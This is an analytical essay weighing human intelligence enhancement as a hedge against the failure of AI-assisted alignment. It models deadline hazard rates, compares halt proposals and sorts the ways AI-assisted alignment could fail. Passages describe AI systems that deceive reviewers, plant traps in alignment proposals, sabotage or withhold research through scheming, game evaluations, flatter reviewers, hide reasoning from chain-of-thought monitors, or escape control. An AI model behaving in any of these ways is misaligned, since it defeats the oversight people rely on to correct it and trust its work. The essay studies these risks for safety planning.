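In this formula, h is the yearly hazard rate, s is the number of years until the method exists, and λ = −ln(1 − h) is the same hazard expressed as a continuous rate. The first factor is the chance that the deadline hasn't passed when the research starts. The second is the chance that the researchers then complete all ten stages before the deadline. With a 5 percent hazard rate and a method in 5 years, the factors are 0.277 and 0.377, and the plan has a 10.4 percent chance of finishing in time.

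The last column of the table below shows a much faster plan, with a wait of 15 years instead of 20 and five research stages instead of ten. Benson-Tilsen has suggested 15 to 20 years for growing up, because John von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at around 20.

| Yearly hazard rate | Median time to deadline | Deadline still ahead after 25 years | Ten stages then finished in time | Plan finishes in time | Faster plan finishes in time |
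|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 47% | 55% | 26% | 40% |
| 5% | 14 years | 28% | 38% | 10% | 22% |
| 10% | 7 years | 7% | 15% | 1% | 5% |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.01% | 0.2% |

The annual hazard rate matters far more than the details of the plan. Raising it from 5 to 20 percent cuts the chance of success about a thousandfold, and the faster plan makes up only a little of that loss. Benson-Tilsen calls a 10 percent rate extremely aggressive. It implies a 79 percent chance of AGI within 15 years, almost exactly the level at which he says confidence becomes unreasonable. Christiano's estimate of even odds of an AI takeover within three years, if development runs at full speed, corresponds to the 20 percent row.

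All of these figures also depend on a strong method being ready in five years. Benson-Tilsen's funding request, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, says the project could fail if strong methods prove infeasible in the next 5 to 20 years. If the method takes 20 years, the plan's chance of finishing in time drops to about 5 percent at a 5 percent hazard rate and 0.2 percent at a 10 percent rate.

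The model also gives a rough estimate of what extra funding could achieve in this neglected field. GeneSmith guessed that $50 million could bring forward one approach, making eggs from stem cells, by about a year. If that brought the whole plan forward by a year, so that a method arrived in 5 years instead of 6, the chance of ruin would fall by 0.5 percentage points at a 5 percent hazard rate, 0.1 at 10 percent and 0.002 at 20 percent. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would therefore cost roughly $100 million, $500 million or $26 billion, respectively. The first two prices look like bargains for reducing the risk of human extinction, but at the third the money would probably do more good elsewhere. The true prices are likely to be higher, because speeding up one approach by a year may not bring the whole plan forward by a year.

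### How the assumptions push the result

Benson-Tilsen called some of the model's background assumptions "rather questionable" in *New cause area*, a post from March (TsviBT, 2026). He still claimed that solving the problem in 40 years rather than 50 would cut existential risk by something like a percentage point, even on fairly aggressive timelines. The calculated reduction is 5 percentage points at a 5 percent hazard rate, 1 point at 10 percent and about 0.01 points at 20 percent, so the claim holds up to a rate of roughly 10 percent.

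The model assumes that ruin is certain unless the plan succeeds. If there is an even chance that AI assistance or something else would prevent ruin, the 2.3-point gain falls to about 1.2 points. This correction applies to the total reduction in risk but not to P(enough time | AI assistance fails), which is already conditional on failure. The 10 percent figure can therefore serve as an estimate of that probability, but only if 5 percent is the hazard rate in the futures where AI assistance fails. Taking the rate from a general timeline forecast assumes that failure and timing are unrelated.

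The model also assumes that enhanced researchers always solve alignment if they have enough time, and very probably within 50 years of getting the method. Benson-Tilsen thinks this isn't crazy, but he says the results should be reduced by the chance that they never succeed. If that chance is one half, every figure in the table halves, and the 2.3-point gain falls to about 0.6 points after both corrections. He thinks enhanced people might still help in other ways, for example by working out how to keep a stronger ban on AGI in force.

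The model also makes the plan look worse than it should by treating the arrival of AGI as the deadline. A slow takeoff could put years between the two. In one scenario, described by a commenter on the FAQ, AI systems learn to build their successors without human help but can pick up deep new skills only by training another model, which keeps the process slow for years. If the deadline came ten years after AGI, and the hazard rates in the table applied to AGI itself, the chance of finishing in time would rise from 10 to 17 percent at the 5 percent rate and from 1 to 3 percent at the 10 percent rate. At the 20 percent rate, it would still be below 0.1 percent.

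Enhancement could also change the hazard rate. A credible plan to make people smarter might lower it by giving developers a reason to hold back. But enhanced people might help build AGI sooner, the worry MIRI raised in 2013.

The assumption of a constant hazard rate is a bigger problem, and correcting it mostly helps Benson-Tilsen's case. Demski, for example, expects the yearly chance of superintelligence to fall sharply if it hasn't arrived by 2030. Companies can't keep increasing their spending on computing power at the present pace for much longer, and a failure by then would be evidence that current methods don't lead to superintelligence. If there is a 50 percent chance that the hazard rate is 20 percent and a 50 percent chance that it is 3 percent, the plan finishes in time in about 13 percent of futures. Using the average rate of 11.5 percent instead gives only 0.5 percent. Even with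 an 80 percent chance of the higher rate and a 20 percent chance of the lower, the plan finishes in time in about 5 percent of futures. This is the best argument for the hedge, because a funder can think fast progress much more likely than slow and still find that the plan has a real chance.

But nearly all of that chance comes from the futures with the low hazard rate, so the value of the hedge depends on how often AI assistance fails in them. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment is so hard that AI assistance would fail in almost every future. In that case, failure is little evidence about how much time there is, and treating the two as independent introduces little error. But a problem too hard for AI assistance even when developers have decades to work on it might well be too hard for enhanced researchers, so the same belief makes it harder to assume that they would succeed. If AI assistance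 usually succeeds when given extra years, most of the failures happen at the 20 percent rate, where the plan has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing in time.

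## Two views of what a halt in AI development should be used for

A long halt in AI development would improve these odds far more than any advance in embryo research, because the hazard rate is close to zero while nobody is building more capable AI. In Benson-Tilsen's model, if a strong method took five years to develop, enhanced researchers would need a halt of about 45 years on average.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to use a halt in roughly this way. Carlsmith also wants restraint, but he doubts that anyone can get decades of it, and he would spend the time available mainly on AI-assisted alignment. He notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that he works at Anthropic and speaks only for himself.

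### Stopping first

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could solve alignment in principle, but not at their present level of ability. Their main worry is overconfidence. Alchemists were often sure that they were close to turning lead into gold, and they couldn't tell that feeling from real knowledge. Modern scientists also cling to theories until experiments force them to let go. Such mistakes usually do little harm, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that a mistake about superintelligence would kill everyone.

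They hope that people a step or two smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting plans to work when they won't. Einstein found general relativity by thinking hard about slight evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites. So they want enhancement to improve judgement more than speed. Nobody has shown that selecting for intelligence would improve judgement, and Einstein spent his last decades on a unified theory that didn't succeed.

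Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancement "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". Even if new medicine took some people well past Einstein's level, they think those people probably couldn't align and build a superintelligence quickly during an arms race. A large number of enhanced researchers might need years or decades, so Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI companies have to shut down first. After that, they would pursue several non-AI approaches. They find enhancement the most promising of these, though they say it's very uncertain whether it would work. They invite people who dislike the idea to support the shutdown anyway and argue about enhancement later.

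This is the strongest form of the timing objection, and it comes from two of enhancement's best-known supporters. If they are right, there is almost no chance of having enough time without restraint on AI development. But their argument assumes that dangerous AI could be near, and they mention 2028 and 2032 as dates when a breakthrough in algorithms might produce it. On a timeline like Benson-Tilsen's, with a median around 2075, enhanced researchers might finish their work before anyone could build such a system.

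### Why they would not leave the problem to AI

Researchers who find alignment too hard naturally think of asking AI for help. Yudkowsky and Soares have two main objections to this, which they explain further in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*.

One is that an AI able to solve the problem would already be dangerous. They think a solution requires a much deeper understanding of intelligence and how to build it, and that scientists have made little progress towards this in seventy years. An AI that could supply that understanding could also make long-term plans and deceive people. In remarks quoted by Carlsmith, Yudkowsky adds that alignment research would require the AI to understand AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security. Those are also the subjects it would need to master to escape control.

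Their other objection is that nobody could check an AI's proposal for solving alignment. Suppose a company asks its best model for a way to align the next one, and the model revises its proposal each time reviewers find a flaw. After twenty rounds, the reviewers can't find anything wrong. The proposal might now be sound, or it might just be too complicated for them to understand. If the model is deceptive, the proposal might contain a trap. Even catching the model in a deception wouldn't tell the company how to make it honest, and training it to stop admitting to bad intentions might only teach it to hide them.

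Yudkowsky argues that checking is hard by pointing to his disagreement with Paul Christiano about alignment. By his account, effective altruists spent ten years arguing about which of them to believe and couldn't settle it, even though he considers both of them honest. He expects effective altruists to do worse with an AI that might be lying.

The two objections depend on each other, because people who could reliably check the answers could get useful work even from a system they didn't trust. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which human researchers had failed to resolve for 80 years, and people did not lose control of the model. That is some evidence against the idea that any AI good enough for very hard research is too dangerous to use. However, mathematicians have reliable ways to check a proof, and nobody has a comparable way to check a plan for aligning superintelligence.

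Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) answers by dividing the research according to how people can check it. In empirical research, experiments can show who is right. For example, developers can train a model to deceive them and test whether their monitoring catches it. In conceptual research, such as an argument that a safety plan covers every way a model might go wrong, people can only think about the argument and debate it. Carlsmith agrees that humanity has a poor record of settling such questions.

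He would automate the empirical work first, then use the resulting AI researchers to run huge numbers of experiments on better ways of checking conceptual work. Even Yudkowsky makes a partial exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because people can see whether its results are good. But Yudkowsky and Soares think that good behaviour in a weaker AI is a poor guide to how it will behave once it is much more capable. If so, the experiments might go well without revealing the problem that matters.

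### Three ways to get the research done

Carlsmith compares three possible sources of alignment research:

- **People at their present level of ability** work out how to build an aligned superintelligence themselves.
- **AI researchers at top human level** do the work. Developers first build AI that can safely perform every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and those systems help with the rest.
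- **Enhanced people** do the work. As before, Carlsmith includes brain emulations in this category.

He used to judge the difficulty of alignment by asking how hard it would be for people working alone, but now thinks that was the wrong question. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research safely at top human level, so building an AI researcher that meets this standard can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. Whenever people could succeed alone, they could also succeed by building AI researchers, and there may be cases where only that approach works.

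That argument shows only that building the AI researchers is no harder than building superintelligence. Carlsmith also believes, with less certainty, that it is much easier, because superintelligence would bring problems of its own and a weaker system is less likely to have any realistic way of taking over. He acknowledges that someone could think nearly all the difficulty lies in safely automating top-level research. Yudkowsky seems close to that view. He doubts that anyone could train an AI to imitate him successfully without it becoming dangerous, because he thinks a mind at that level would start to reflect on itself and what it wants.

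The comparison with people working alone also doesn't show that AI researchers are better than enhanced people. Carlsmith's preference between those two depends on how much time there is. AI researchers can work quickly and in many copies, so they might keep up with other AI systems that are improving AI, while enhanced people would be few and would think at biological speed. But he says that with extreme restraint, enhanced people might be preferable, depending on the details.

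The main advantage of enhanced humans over AI is that they might have human values by default, whereas developers would have to work out how to give such values to an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this too, though they would enhance people only slowly, choose visibly altruistic people, and put them in well-designed institutions. Carlsmith is more doubtful. He thinks people are safe to live with largely because no individual has the power to take over, and he warns that enhanced people with that power might use it. People are also less willing than a well-designed AI might be to let others correct them or shut them down.

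Carlsmith worries that enhancement would demand too much restraint, especially if timelines are short and takeoff is fast, but he still sees cases where it might be the only way forward. These cases are of two kinds, and enhancement would have to provide something different in each.

In one kind of world where AI-assisted alignment fails, research at top human level would be enough, but people can't build an AI that they trust to do it. Enhanced people might help there even if they were no better than today's best researchers, because there would be more researchers at that level. In the other kind, research at top human level isn't enough, however much of it AI systems do. Enhanced people would then have to do something that thousands of copies of a top researcher couldn't, and Carlsmith points out that anyone counting on them needs to explain why they would do better. Yudkowsky and Soares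 argue that people beyond Einstein's level would be much better at recognising their own mistakes. This is a reasonable hope, but they offer little direct evidence for it.

### The two uses need different halts

In his 2026 essay, Carlsmith addresses Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal. He expects biological enhancement to need more than a decade of restraint, because somebody has to develop the method, create the enhanced people, and then wait for them to do the research. AI might speed up the first stage, but it wouldn't make a child grow up faster or a biological brain think faster. He thinks a serious international effort might secure a few years of restraint, but doubts that the restraint could last for decades.

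A halt meant for enhancement would also have different rules.

| | Halt for generational enhancement | Halt for AI-assisted alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Decades | Even a few extra years could help |
| **AI research** | Governments could ban nearly all of it | Researchers need capable models and the computing power to run them |
| **How it ends** | Enhanced researchers find a solution they can justify trusting | Developers move up one level of capability at a time, as they meet the safety standard for each |
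| **If it collapses after five years** | The oldest enhanced children are at most about four | Researchers keep whatever they have learned |

The difference in the last row seems especially important. AI-assisted alignment can benefit from each extra year, while generational enhancement gains almost nothing in the first twenty years. If negotiators aimed for a forty-year halt and got ten years, the enhanced children would still be in primary school, but alignment researchers would be much better off.

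The AI Futures Project has proposed a slowdown closer to Carlsmith's. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. In *AI 2040 Plan A*, people spend many years with AI systems at roughly human level before handing over to them. A child conceived in December 2026 would turn 13 in 2040, so even this slowdown would end too early for generational enhancement.

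A halt could combine the two uses by starting with AI-assisted research and continuing for longer if that failed, but research on AI tends to produce better algorithms, which can leak to secret projects and make the halt harder to sustain. A near-total ban avoids much of that problem but rules out most AI assistance. Carlsmith adds that enhanced people might eventually have to do alignment research on real AI systems anyway, and would then face the same problem.

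Longer halts also leave more time for deaths and catastrophes, some of which safe superintelligence might have prevented. Carlsmith uses a yearly risk of 0.75 percent that an average person dies and 0.1 percent that a catastrophe unrelated to AI ruins humanity's future. If those rates stayed constant, the chance of death for that person would be about 4 percent over a five-year halt and 29 percent over 45 years. The chance of such a catastrophe would be about 0.5 percent and 4 percent. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by Bostrom, which concludes that, for the sake of people alive today, a slowdown should generally last a few years at most. Carlsmith gives much more weight to future generations and would accept a longer slowdown if the risk from AI kept falling.

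A 45-year halt is well worth it if superintelligence would otherwise almost certainly kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. But if a few years of AI-assisted research would remove most of the risk, the next forty years of the halt are much harder to justify.

The choice between the two uses therefore depends heavily on how likely AI assistance is to work. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a five-year halt and a 5 percent chance of one long enough for enhancement, and that enhancement would have a 50 percent chance of success if the halt were long enough. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented.

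An optimist thinks that either halt would raise AI assistance's chance of success from 40 to 60 percent, while a pessimist thinks the rise would be only from 2 to 4 percent. Both give the short halt a 30 percent chance of happening, the long halt a 5 percent chance, and enhancement a 50 percent chance of working if the long halt happens. For the optimist, using the short halt for AI assistance adds 6 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival (30 percent of 20 points). Enhancement adds 1 point, because it matters only when the long halt happens and AI assistance still fails (5 percent × 40 percent × 50 percent). For the pessimist, the short halt adds 0.6 points and enhancement adds 2.4. The optimist would therefore put money into AI assistance, and the pessimist would put it into enhancement.

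### Enhancement as a second step

For Yudkowsky and Soares, enhancement is the second step of a plan that begins with a halt, so it is useful only if the halt succeeds. If the halt fails, they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Enhancement is not a hedge for them against the failure of AI-assisted alignment, because they expect that approach to fail and have no plan that relies on it.

A funder who is more hopeful about AI assistance could still treat the halt and enhancement together as a hedge. Its chance of working when AI assistance fails would be:

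P(long halt | AI assistance fails) × P(enhancement works | AI assistance fails, long halt)

If the first probability is 10 percent and the second is 40 percent, the hedge works in 4 percent of failures. Doubling either probability would double that figure. But a long halt would also give ordinary researchers and other non-AI approaches more time, while enhancement without a halt would achieve almost nothing on this view. So if a dollar could raise either probability by the same proportion, it would do more good spent on the halt.

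That isn't a reason to delay enhancement research until a halt begins, because each year of preparation beforehand shortens the halt that enhancement needs by a year. The estimate of 45 years for a halt includes five years to develop a strong method. If the method were ready on the first day, 40 years would be enough, and if the first enhanced children were already twenty, the halt would need to last only about 20 years. A shorter halt is valuable if governments are unlikely to keep one going for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want much more investment in enhancement than it gets now.

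Enhancing adults would save even more time. In an interview that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky suggested having AI search for treatments to make adults smarter, because "we do not have time to raise kids from scratch". He also thought that an AI capable of finding them would probably be dangerous enough to kill everyone. The book's website is less pessimistic on that point and says that carefully targeted AI for biotechnology might help. If people could get such treatments without dangerous AI, the halt would not have to last long enough for enhanced children to grow up, though the enhanced adults might still need years or decades to do the research.

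### What Carlsmith has to fall back on

Carlsmith lists many ways AI-assisted alignment could fail, and he supports cautious work on enhancement, including with AI's help. The alternatives to AI assistance he names are an alignment problem that turns out to be easy, long timelines, a sustained global pause, and using AI to develop brain emulation quickly. He thinks it would be unwise to rely on any of them.

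Carlsmith does describe how a failure of AI-assisted alignment might lead to a long pause. Even AI systems that can't do all of alignment research might produce convincing evidence that the problem is too hard for the present approach. That evidence could persuade governments to accept a pause, which could give people time to develop enhancement. For this to work, the failure has to become obvious while people can still stop AI development, and the pause has to last for decades, which Carlsmith considers difficult. If nobody has prepared an enhancement method by then, the pause must also cover the years needed to develop one.

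Brain emulation fits his plan better, because it could produce researchers who work quickly, can be copied many times, and don't need to grow up first. AI that people don't trust with alignment might still help develop emulation, since he expects biological research to be easier to check than conceptual work on alignment. But he thinks scientists are far from emulations that people could trust as they trust humans, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem. He expects emulation to take longer than building capable AI researchers, even with a lot of AI help, and to require significant restraint in AI development as well.

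In his 2025 essay on paths and waystations, Carlsmith complained that many approaches to alignment seem to imply that "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die". His own plan is open to a version of that complaint. If AI assistance fails and people can secure only a few years of restraint, he has no alternative that he expects to be ready in time. He could fairly reply that nobody else has one either, and that a backup with a small chance of working shouldn't take much money from a plan with a good chance. That is a reason to spend little on enhancement, but not to wait until AI assistance fails before spending anything, because a fallback that takes decades would then have no head start.

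## Which failures of AI-assisted alignment leave decades

AI-assisted alignment might fail because a company runs out of time, or because the problem is too hard for any number of AI researchers. The first failure suggests that enhanced children would have had little time, since a company that runs out of time has probably been through a fast takeoff. The second doesn't suggest an early deadline, because a problem that hard would be too hard in 2030 or in 2070. Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research sorts the possible failures by cause, so we can ask how strongly each one points to an early deadline.

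### Six ways to fail

The mildest failure is that AI isn't yet good enough to do the research. Carlsmith doesn't expect this to last until the deadline. He thinks an AI able to escape human control could probably also do alignment research as well as the best people, and that it would eventually need to, because it would have to solve the alignment problem for itself. If he is right, people still have time while AI can't do the research, because it probably can't take over either. The exception would be an AI that could escape control despite being poor at forming new concepts. As AI improves, this failure ends, and AI-assisted alignment either starts to work or fails in some other way.

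AI-assisted alignment could also fail because companies have too little time to use AI that can do the research. Research that makes AI more capable is often easier to check than alignment research, so companies may automate it first. Carlsmith worries that by the time they have learned to automate harder kinds of science, the intelligence explosion may have used up most of the time alignment needed. This failure is evidence of a fast takeoff, but it is evidence of a short deadline only if fast takeoffs tend to come with short timelines, as Forethought argues they do.

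A company might also have enough time but put too few resources into the work. Carlsmith lists possible shortages of computing power, staff, money and leaders' attention. He also notes that getting AI to do a particular job well takes a lot of tedious engineering, and that alignment, as a young field, has few examples of good research to train on and few experts to give feedback. Forethought expects that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, the safety field will be short of skilled people and unable to spend most of its money well. With more years, the field could train researchers and start organisations. A shortage of resources is therefore a moderate sign of a short timeline, although leaders who don't care about safety could withhold resources on any timeline.

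Carlsmith, one of the plan's main defenders, says these practical failures worry him more directly than the possibility that alignment research is too hard to automate in principle, or that early AI systems will sabotage it. The practical failures tend to occur when AI development is fast.

AI-assisted alignment could also fail because nobody can evaluate the research the AI produces. Suppose a company asks an AI for an argument that the company's monitoring system would catch every dangerous plan. The AI might cheat by finding a way to score well without doing the task, or it might flatter the reviewers by building on what they already believe. The reviewers might also not know what to make of the argument. They would at least have good evidence that a human colleague was trying to do honest work, but they may lack that evidence about an AI.

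Other AI systems could help the reviewers by splitting the argument into small questions or by debating it in front of them. Carlsmith isn't sure how much this would help. He doubts that a huge team of average online workers could judge a new string theory paper, even with both kinds of help. But at first the plan only requires reviewers to judge work at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier than judging superhuman work.

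Whether this failure is evidence about the deadline depends on how widespread the difficulty is. If developers can't tell good AI research from bad in general, progress towards more capable AI slows down too, and the deadline moves later. In that case, companies would also have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem. But if the difficulty affects only the conceptual parts of alignment research, AI progress continues at full speed and the failure gives no evidence about the timing of the deadline.

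AI might also sabotage the research, or hold back its best ideas, because it is seeking power. Carlsmith calls this scheming. He asks whether a team of Einsteins could have led physics in the wrong direction while the other physicists were watching for it. Experiments and proofs would have made that difficult, but sabotage is harder to detect in work that people can judge only by argument.

Finally, the problem might be too hard for any amount of research at top human level, even if the AI researchers first built somewhat better successors. Carlsmith says it is far from clear that enhanced people would be enough in that case.

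| Failure | Sign of a short deadline? | Would people notice in time? | Could enhanced researchers repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI can't yet do the research** | No. The deadline is probably still some way off. | Yes | Yes, by doing the research themselves |
| **Too little time** | Yes. It points to a fast takeoff, and probably to a short timeline. | Yes, but far too late to start on enhancement | Only if they had done most of the work before takeoff |
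| **Too few resources** | Somewhat, because a short timeline gives the safety field less time to grow | Partly. Budgets are easy to see, but nobody knows how much is enough. | Yes if the field lacks skilled people, no if company leaders won't pay or listen |
| **Nobody can evaluate the research** | No. It may point to a later deadline if the same difficulty slows AI progress. | Yes if the reviewers are baffled, no if a bad argument persuades them | Quite possibly, because they might be better judges |
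| **AI withholds or spoils its work** | Unclear | Probably not, because the AI is trying to hide it | Perhaps, by catching the sabotage or finding a way to train AI that doesn't scheme |
| **The problem is too hard** | No | Perhaps, if the research produces convincing evidence of it | Only if they can do what thousands of copies of a top researcher can't |

### Failures that have nothing to do with speed

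Several of these failures have little connection with speed, but that doesn't mean they leave decades for enhancement. A failure unrelated to speed doesn't lengthen the deadline, so the odds of having enough time stay the same.

Suppose one person gives a 5 percent chance that there will be enough time for enhancement, another gives 40 percent, and both learn that alignment is too hard for any number of AI researchers. If alignment is equally hard on every timeline, neither should change their estimate. Believing that alignment is extremely hard therefore answers only the claim that failure lowers the odds below what the timeline forecast already implies. It doesn't answer someone who doubts there will be enough time because they expect advanced AI by 2030.

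A failure of AI-assisted alignment can raise the odds of having enough time for enhancement only if its cause also slows AI down. Suppose that in 40 of 100 futures, nobody can reliably judge AI's research in any field. Progress is slow in those futures, and 20 of them leave enough time for enhancement, compared with 10 of the other 60. The chance of enough time is then 30 percent overall. If AI assistance fails in all 40 futures because of this difficulty, learning that it failed for this reason raises the chance to 50 percent. A shortage of training data in every field could have the same effect, but a shortage of good alignment research to train on would not.

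The time available also depends on whether it is counted from the failure or from the start of enhancement. Except where AI can't yet do the research, these failures happen after AI has matched the best human researchers, so only the rest of the takeoff remains. If AI reaches that level in 2060 and the alignment work goes wrong within two years, almost no time is left after the failure. But a child conceived in December 2026 would be 34 by the end of 2061 and might have spent a decade on alignment. Most failures that "leave decades" would do so because they came late, which would help only people who had begun working on enhancement long before.

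### The failures that enhancement would repair

Extra decades are worth nothing to the hedge if enhanced researchers couldn't have fixed what went wrong. A funder should therefore look only at the failures they could fix, and ask how often those come with enough time. In symbols, the hedge's chance of working when AI assistance fails is

P(repairable | AI assistance fails) × P(enough time | AI assistance fails, repairable)

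where "repairable" means that enhanced researchers would succeed if they had enough time.

The second probability can differ a lot from P(enough time | AI assistance fails), because some kinds of failure are easier to repair than others. If a company ran out of time for research that top human experts could have done, a few hundred more such experts working in the decades before might well have finished it. But this is the kind of failure most closely tied to short deadlines. Failure on a problem too hard for top human researchers isn't tied to short deadlines, but such a problem is also the hardest for enhanced people to solve.

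Enhancement seems most promising where alignment research was flawed and nobody noticed, either because people couldn't evaluate it or because an AI had sabotaged it. These failures don't obviously depend on speed, and people with better judgement might prevent them.

The table below uses invented numbers for 100 failures. It assumes that 30 percent of all futures leave enough time, that the same percentage applies to failures unrelated to speed, and that within each row the chance of a repair doesn't depend on the time available. It leaves out cases where AI can't yet do the research, since those end in success or in one of the other failures.

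| Cause | Failures | Enough time | Repairable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time or too few resources | 40 | 2 (5%) | 28 (70%) | 1.4 |
| Bad research that nobody caught | 40 | 12 (30%) | 20 (50%) | 6 |
| Problem too hard | 20 | 6 (30%) | 2 (10%) | 0.6 |
| **All failures** | **100** | **20** | **50** | **8** |

Twenty percent of failures leave enough time for human intelligence enhancement, but only 16 percent of the repairable ones do (8 of 50). Enhancement works as a hedge in 8 percent of failures, and three-quarters of these successes are in cases where nobody caught bad research.

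If 70 of the 100 failures came from too little time or too few resources, 20 from uncaught bad research and 10 from a problem that was too hard, only about 10 percent of the repairable failures would leave enough time. If the split were 10, 70 and 20 instead, 26 percent would. So the most likely kind of failure matters a good deal, even to someone who is sure that AI assistance will fail.

Enhanced people might also need less time to fix a failure of judgement. If AI systems produce the research and the difficulty is telling good from bad, enhanced people need to be trained adults when the AI systems do the work, but don't need to complete a long research programme of their own. In Benson-Tilsen's 2022 model, with a 5 percent hazard rate and a method ready in five years, enhanced people start work before the deadline in 28 percent of futures but finish in only 10 percent. If they only had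 to judge AI research, their chance of success would be closer to 28 percent, provided the takeoff lasted long enough for them to read it.

Somebody would still have to know which judges to trust. Carlsmith worries that some of the people making critical decisions could stay wrong about alignment even after far more research than anyone has done. If enhanced researchers reached opposite conclusions about an AI's proposal, the people running the company would be in much the same position as they are now with Yudkowsky and Christiano, who disagree. Enhancement would help most if greater ability made experts agree more often, and nobody knows whether it would.

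### Reasons to expect fewer failures on short timelines

All this assumes that haste causes more failures on short timelines, but there are three arguments that early AI might be easier to handle.

In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. If timelines are short, he argues, the first models able to do top-level research will probably resemble them, with similar training and a similar habit of reasoning in writing, so they might not scheme either. He also points out that alignment research may not require an AI with long-term goals. The field aims at a distant result, but a model could contribute by doing one limited task at a time.

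Forethought argues that models that start by learning from human text acquire a deep understanding of human values, which makes it relatively easy for later training to get them to act on those values. It says a system that had learned from scratch to win strategy games like StarCraft would seem much harder to teach human goals. With a longer timeline, the decisive systems are more likely to come from some other training method, perhaps after the present one has reached its limits.

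The oldest of the three arguments is about spare computing power. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) said that shorter timelines were more likely to lead to a slower takeoff because of less "compute overhang". The idea is that if researchers discover how to build human-level AI while the world has few suitable chips, companies can run only a limited number of copies and have to build more factories and data centres to run many more. If the discovery comes twenty years later, the chips already exist, and a company could run vast numbers of copies within weeks.

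A slower takeoff starting in 2030 wouldn't give enhanced children much chance to grow up and contribute unless it lasted about twenty years. But if AI assistance usually succeeds on short timelines, a larger share of its failures will happen on long timelines, when enhanced people may already be adults.

If short and long timelines are equally likely, and enhancement has enough time in 60 percent of long timelines and no short ones, the overall chance of enough time is 30 percent. If AI assistance fails in 60 percent of short timelines and 40 percent of long ones, the chance given failure is 24 percent. If those failure rates are swapped, it is 36 percent. But if short timelines have a 90 percent chance, the overall chance of enough time is only 6 percent, and the chance given failure is about 9 percent even with the higher failure rate on long timelines. These arguments can raise the chance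 that enhancement has enough time, but that chance stays low if long timelines are very unlikely.

Some of these arguments have also held up better than others. OpenAI made its argument when there was far less AI hardware. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in September, says the company's computing power had grown significantly since 2025. The report also gives some support to the idea that a late discovery could draw on chips already in use for other things. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59 percent, and other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power. So a company can shift its chips between uses within days. But if an early takeoff came mostly from better software, as Forethought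 expects, a shortage of chips wouldn't slow it much.

The resemblance between early research AI and today's models is also less reassuring than it was, because today's models are changing. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues studied two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning less useful to a monitor: solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and controlling what the written reasoning shows. Models that predict text better before any further training tend to be better at reasoning silently. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can give it more control over its written reasoning, and so can training on text from other models. The measures of both abilities are imperfect, but the researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their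 reasoning as they become more intelligent.

On this evidence, models could lose one of the properties Carlsmith was counting on, within a short timeline and without a change of paradigm. Extra control over written reasoning can come from reinforcement learning. This also weakens the contrast with game-playing systems, because models that start from human text now get much of their later training in a similar way.

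The main reason to link failure to short timelines is that people need time to find and correct mistakes, and none of the three arguments removes that reason. The arguments about human text and scheming concern whether the AI can be trusted, so they matter little for a company that has a trustworthy AI researcher but only four months to use it. Forethought itself still expects less risk of AI takeover on longer timelines. The link is probably weaker than the timing objection assumes, but we would need much better evidence to conclude that failure is more likely on longer timelines.

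### What AI research agents could do in 2026

By late 2026, AI being unable to do the research was becoming a less likely reason for AI-assisted alignment to fail. The best figures on AI's research ability come from AI research in general, which is a reasonable guide to experimental alignment work but a poor guide to conceptual work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment was a pilot to test the method, and it compared two models rather than work with and without AI. The task was also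 about as easy to evaluate as research gets, because it only requires timing a program.

In its November report, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed real tasks its researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
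| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kinds of task changed over the same months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Results also varied a lot between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks checking on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

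Two details in OpenAI's September report are more relevant to alignment than the success rates. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. And when OpenAI measured success between January and July, it counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish. This is a sensible way to measure progress, but it excludes the kind of work where AI-assisted alignment might fail without anyone noticing. An agent could succeed at every task in the sample and still be unreliable at judging whether a safety plan has a flaw.

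In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". The company had sampled some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited people with those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the next model they discussed, they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. People may therefore not remain the main source of research ideas for long. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when a child conceived in December 2026 would be about six months old.

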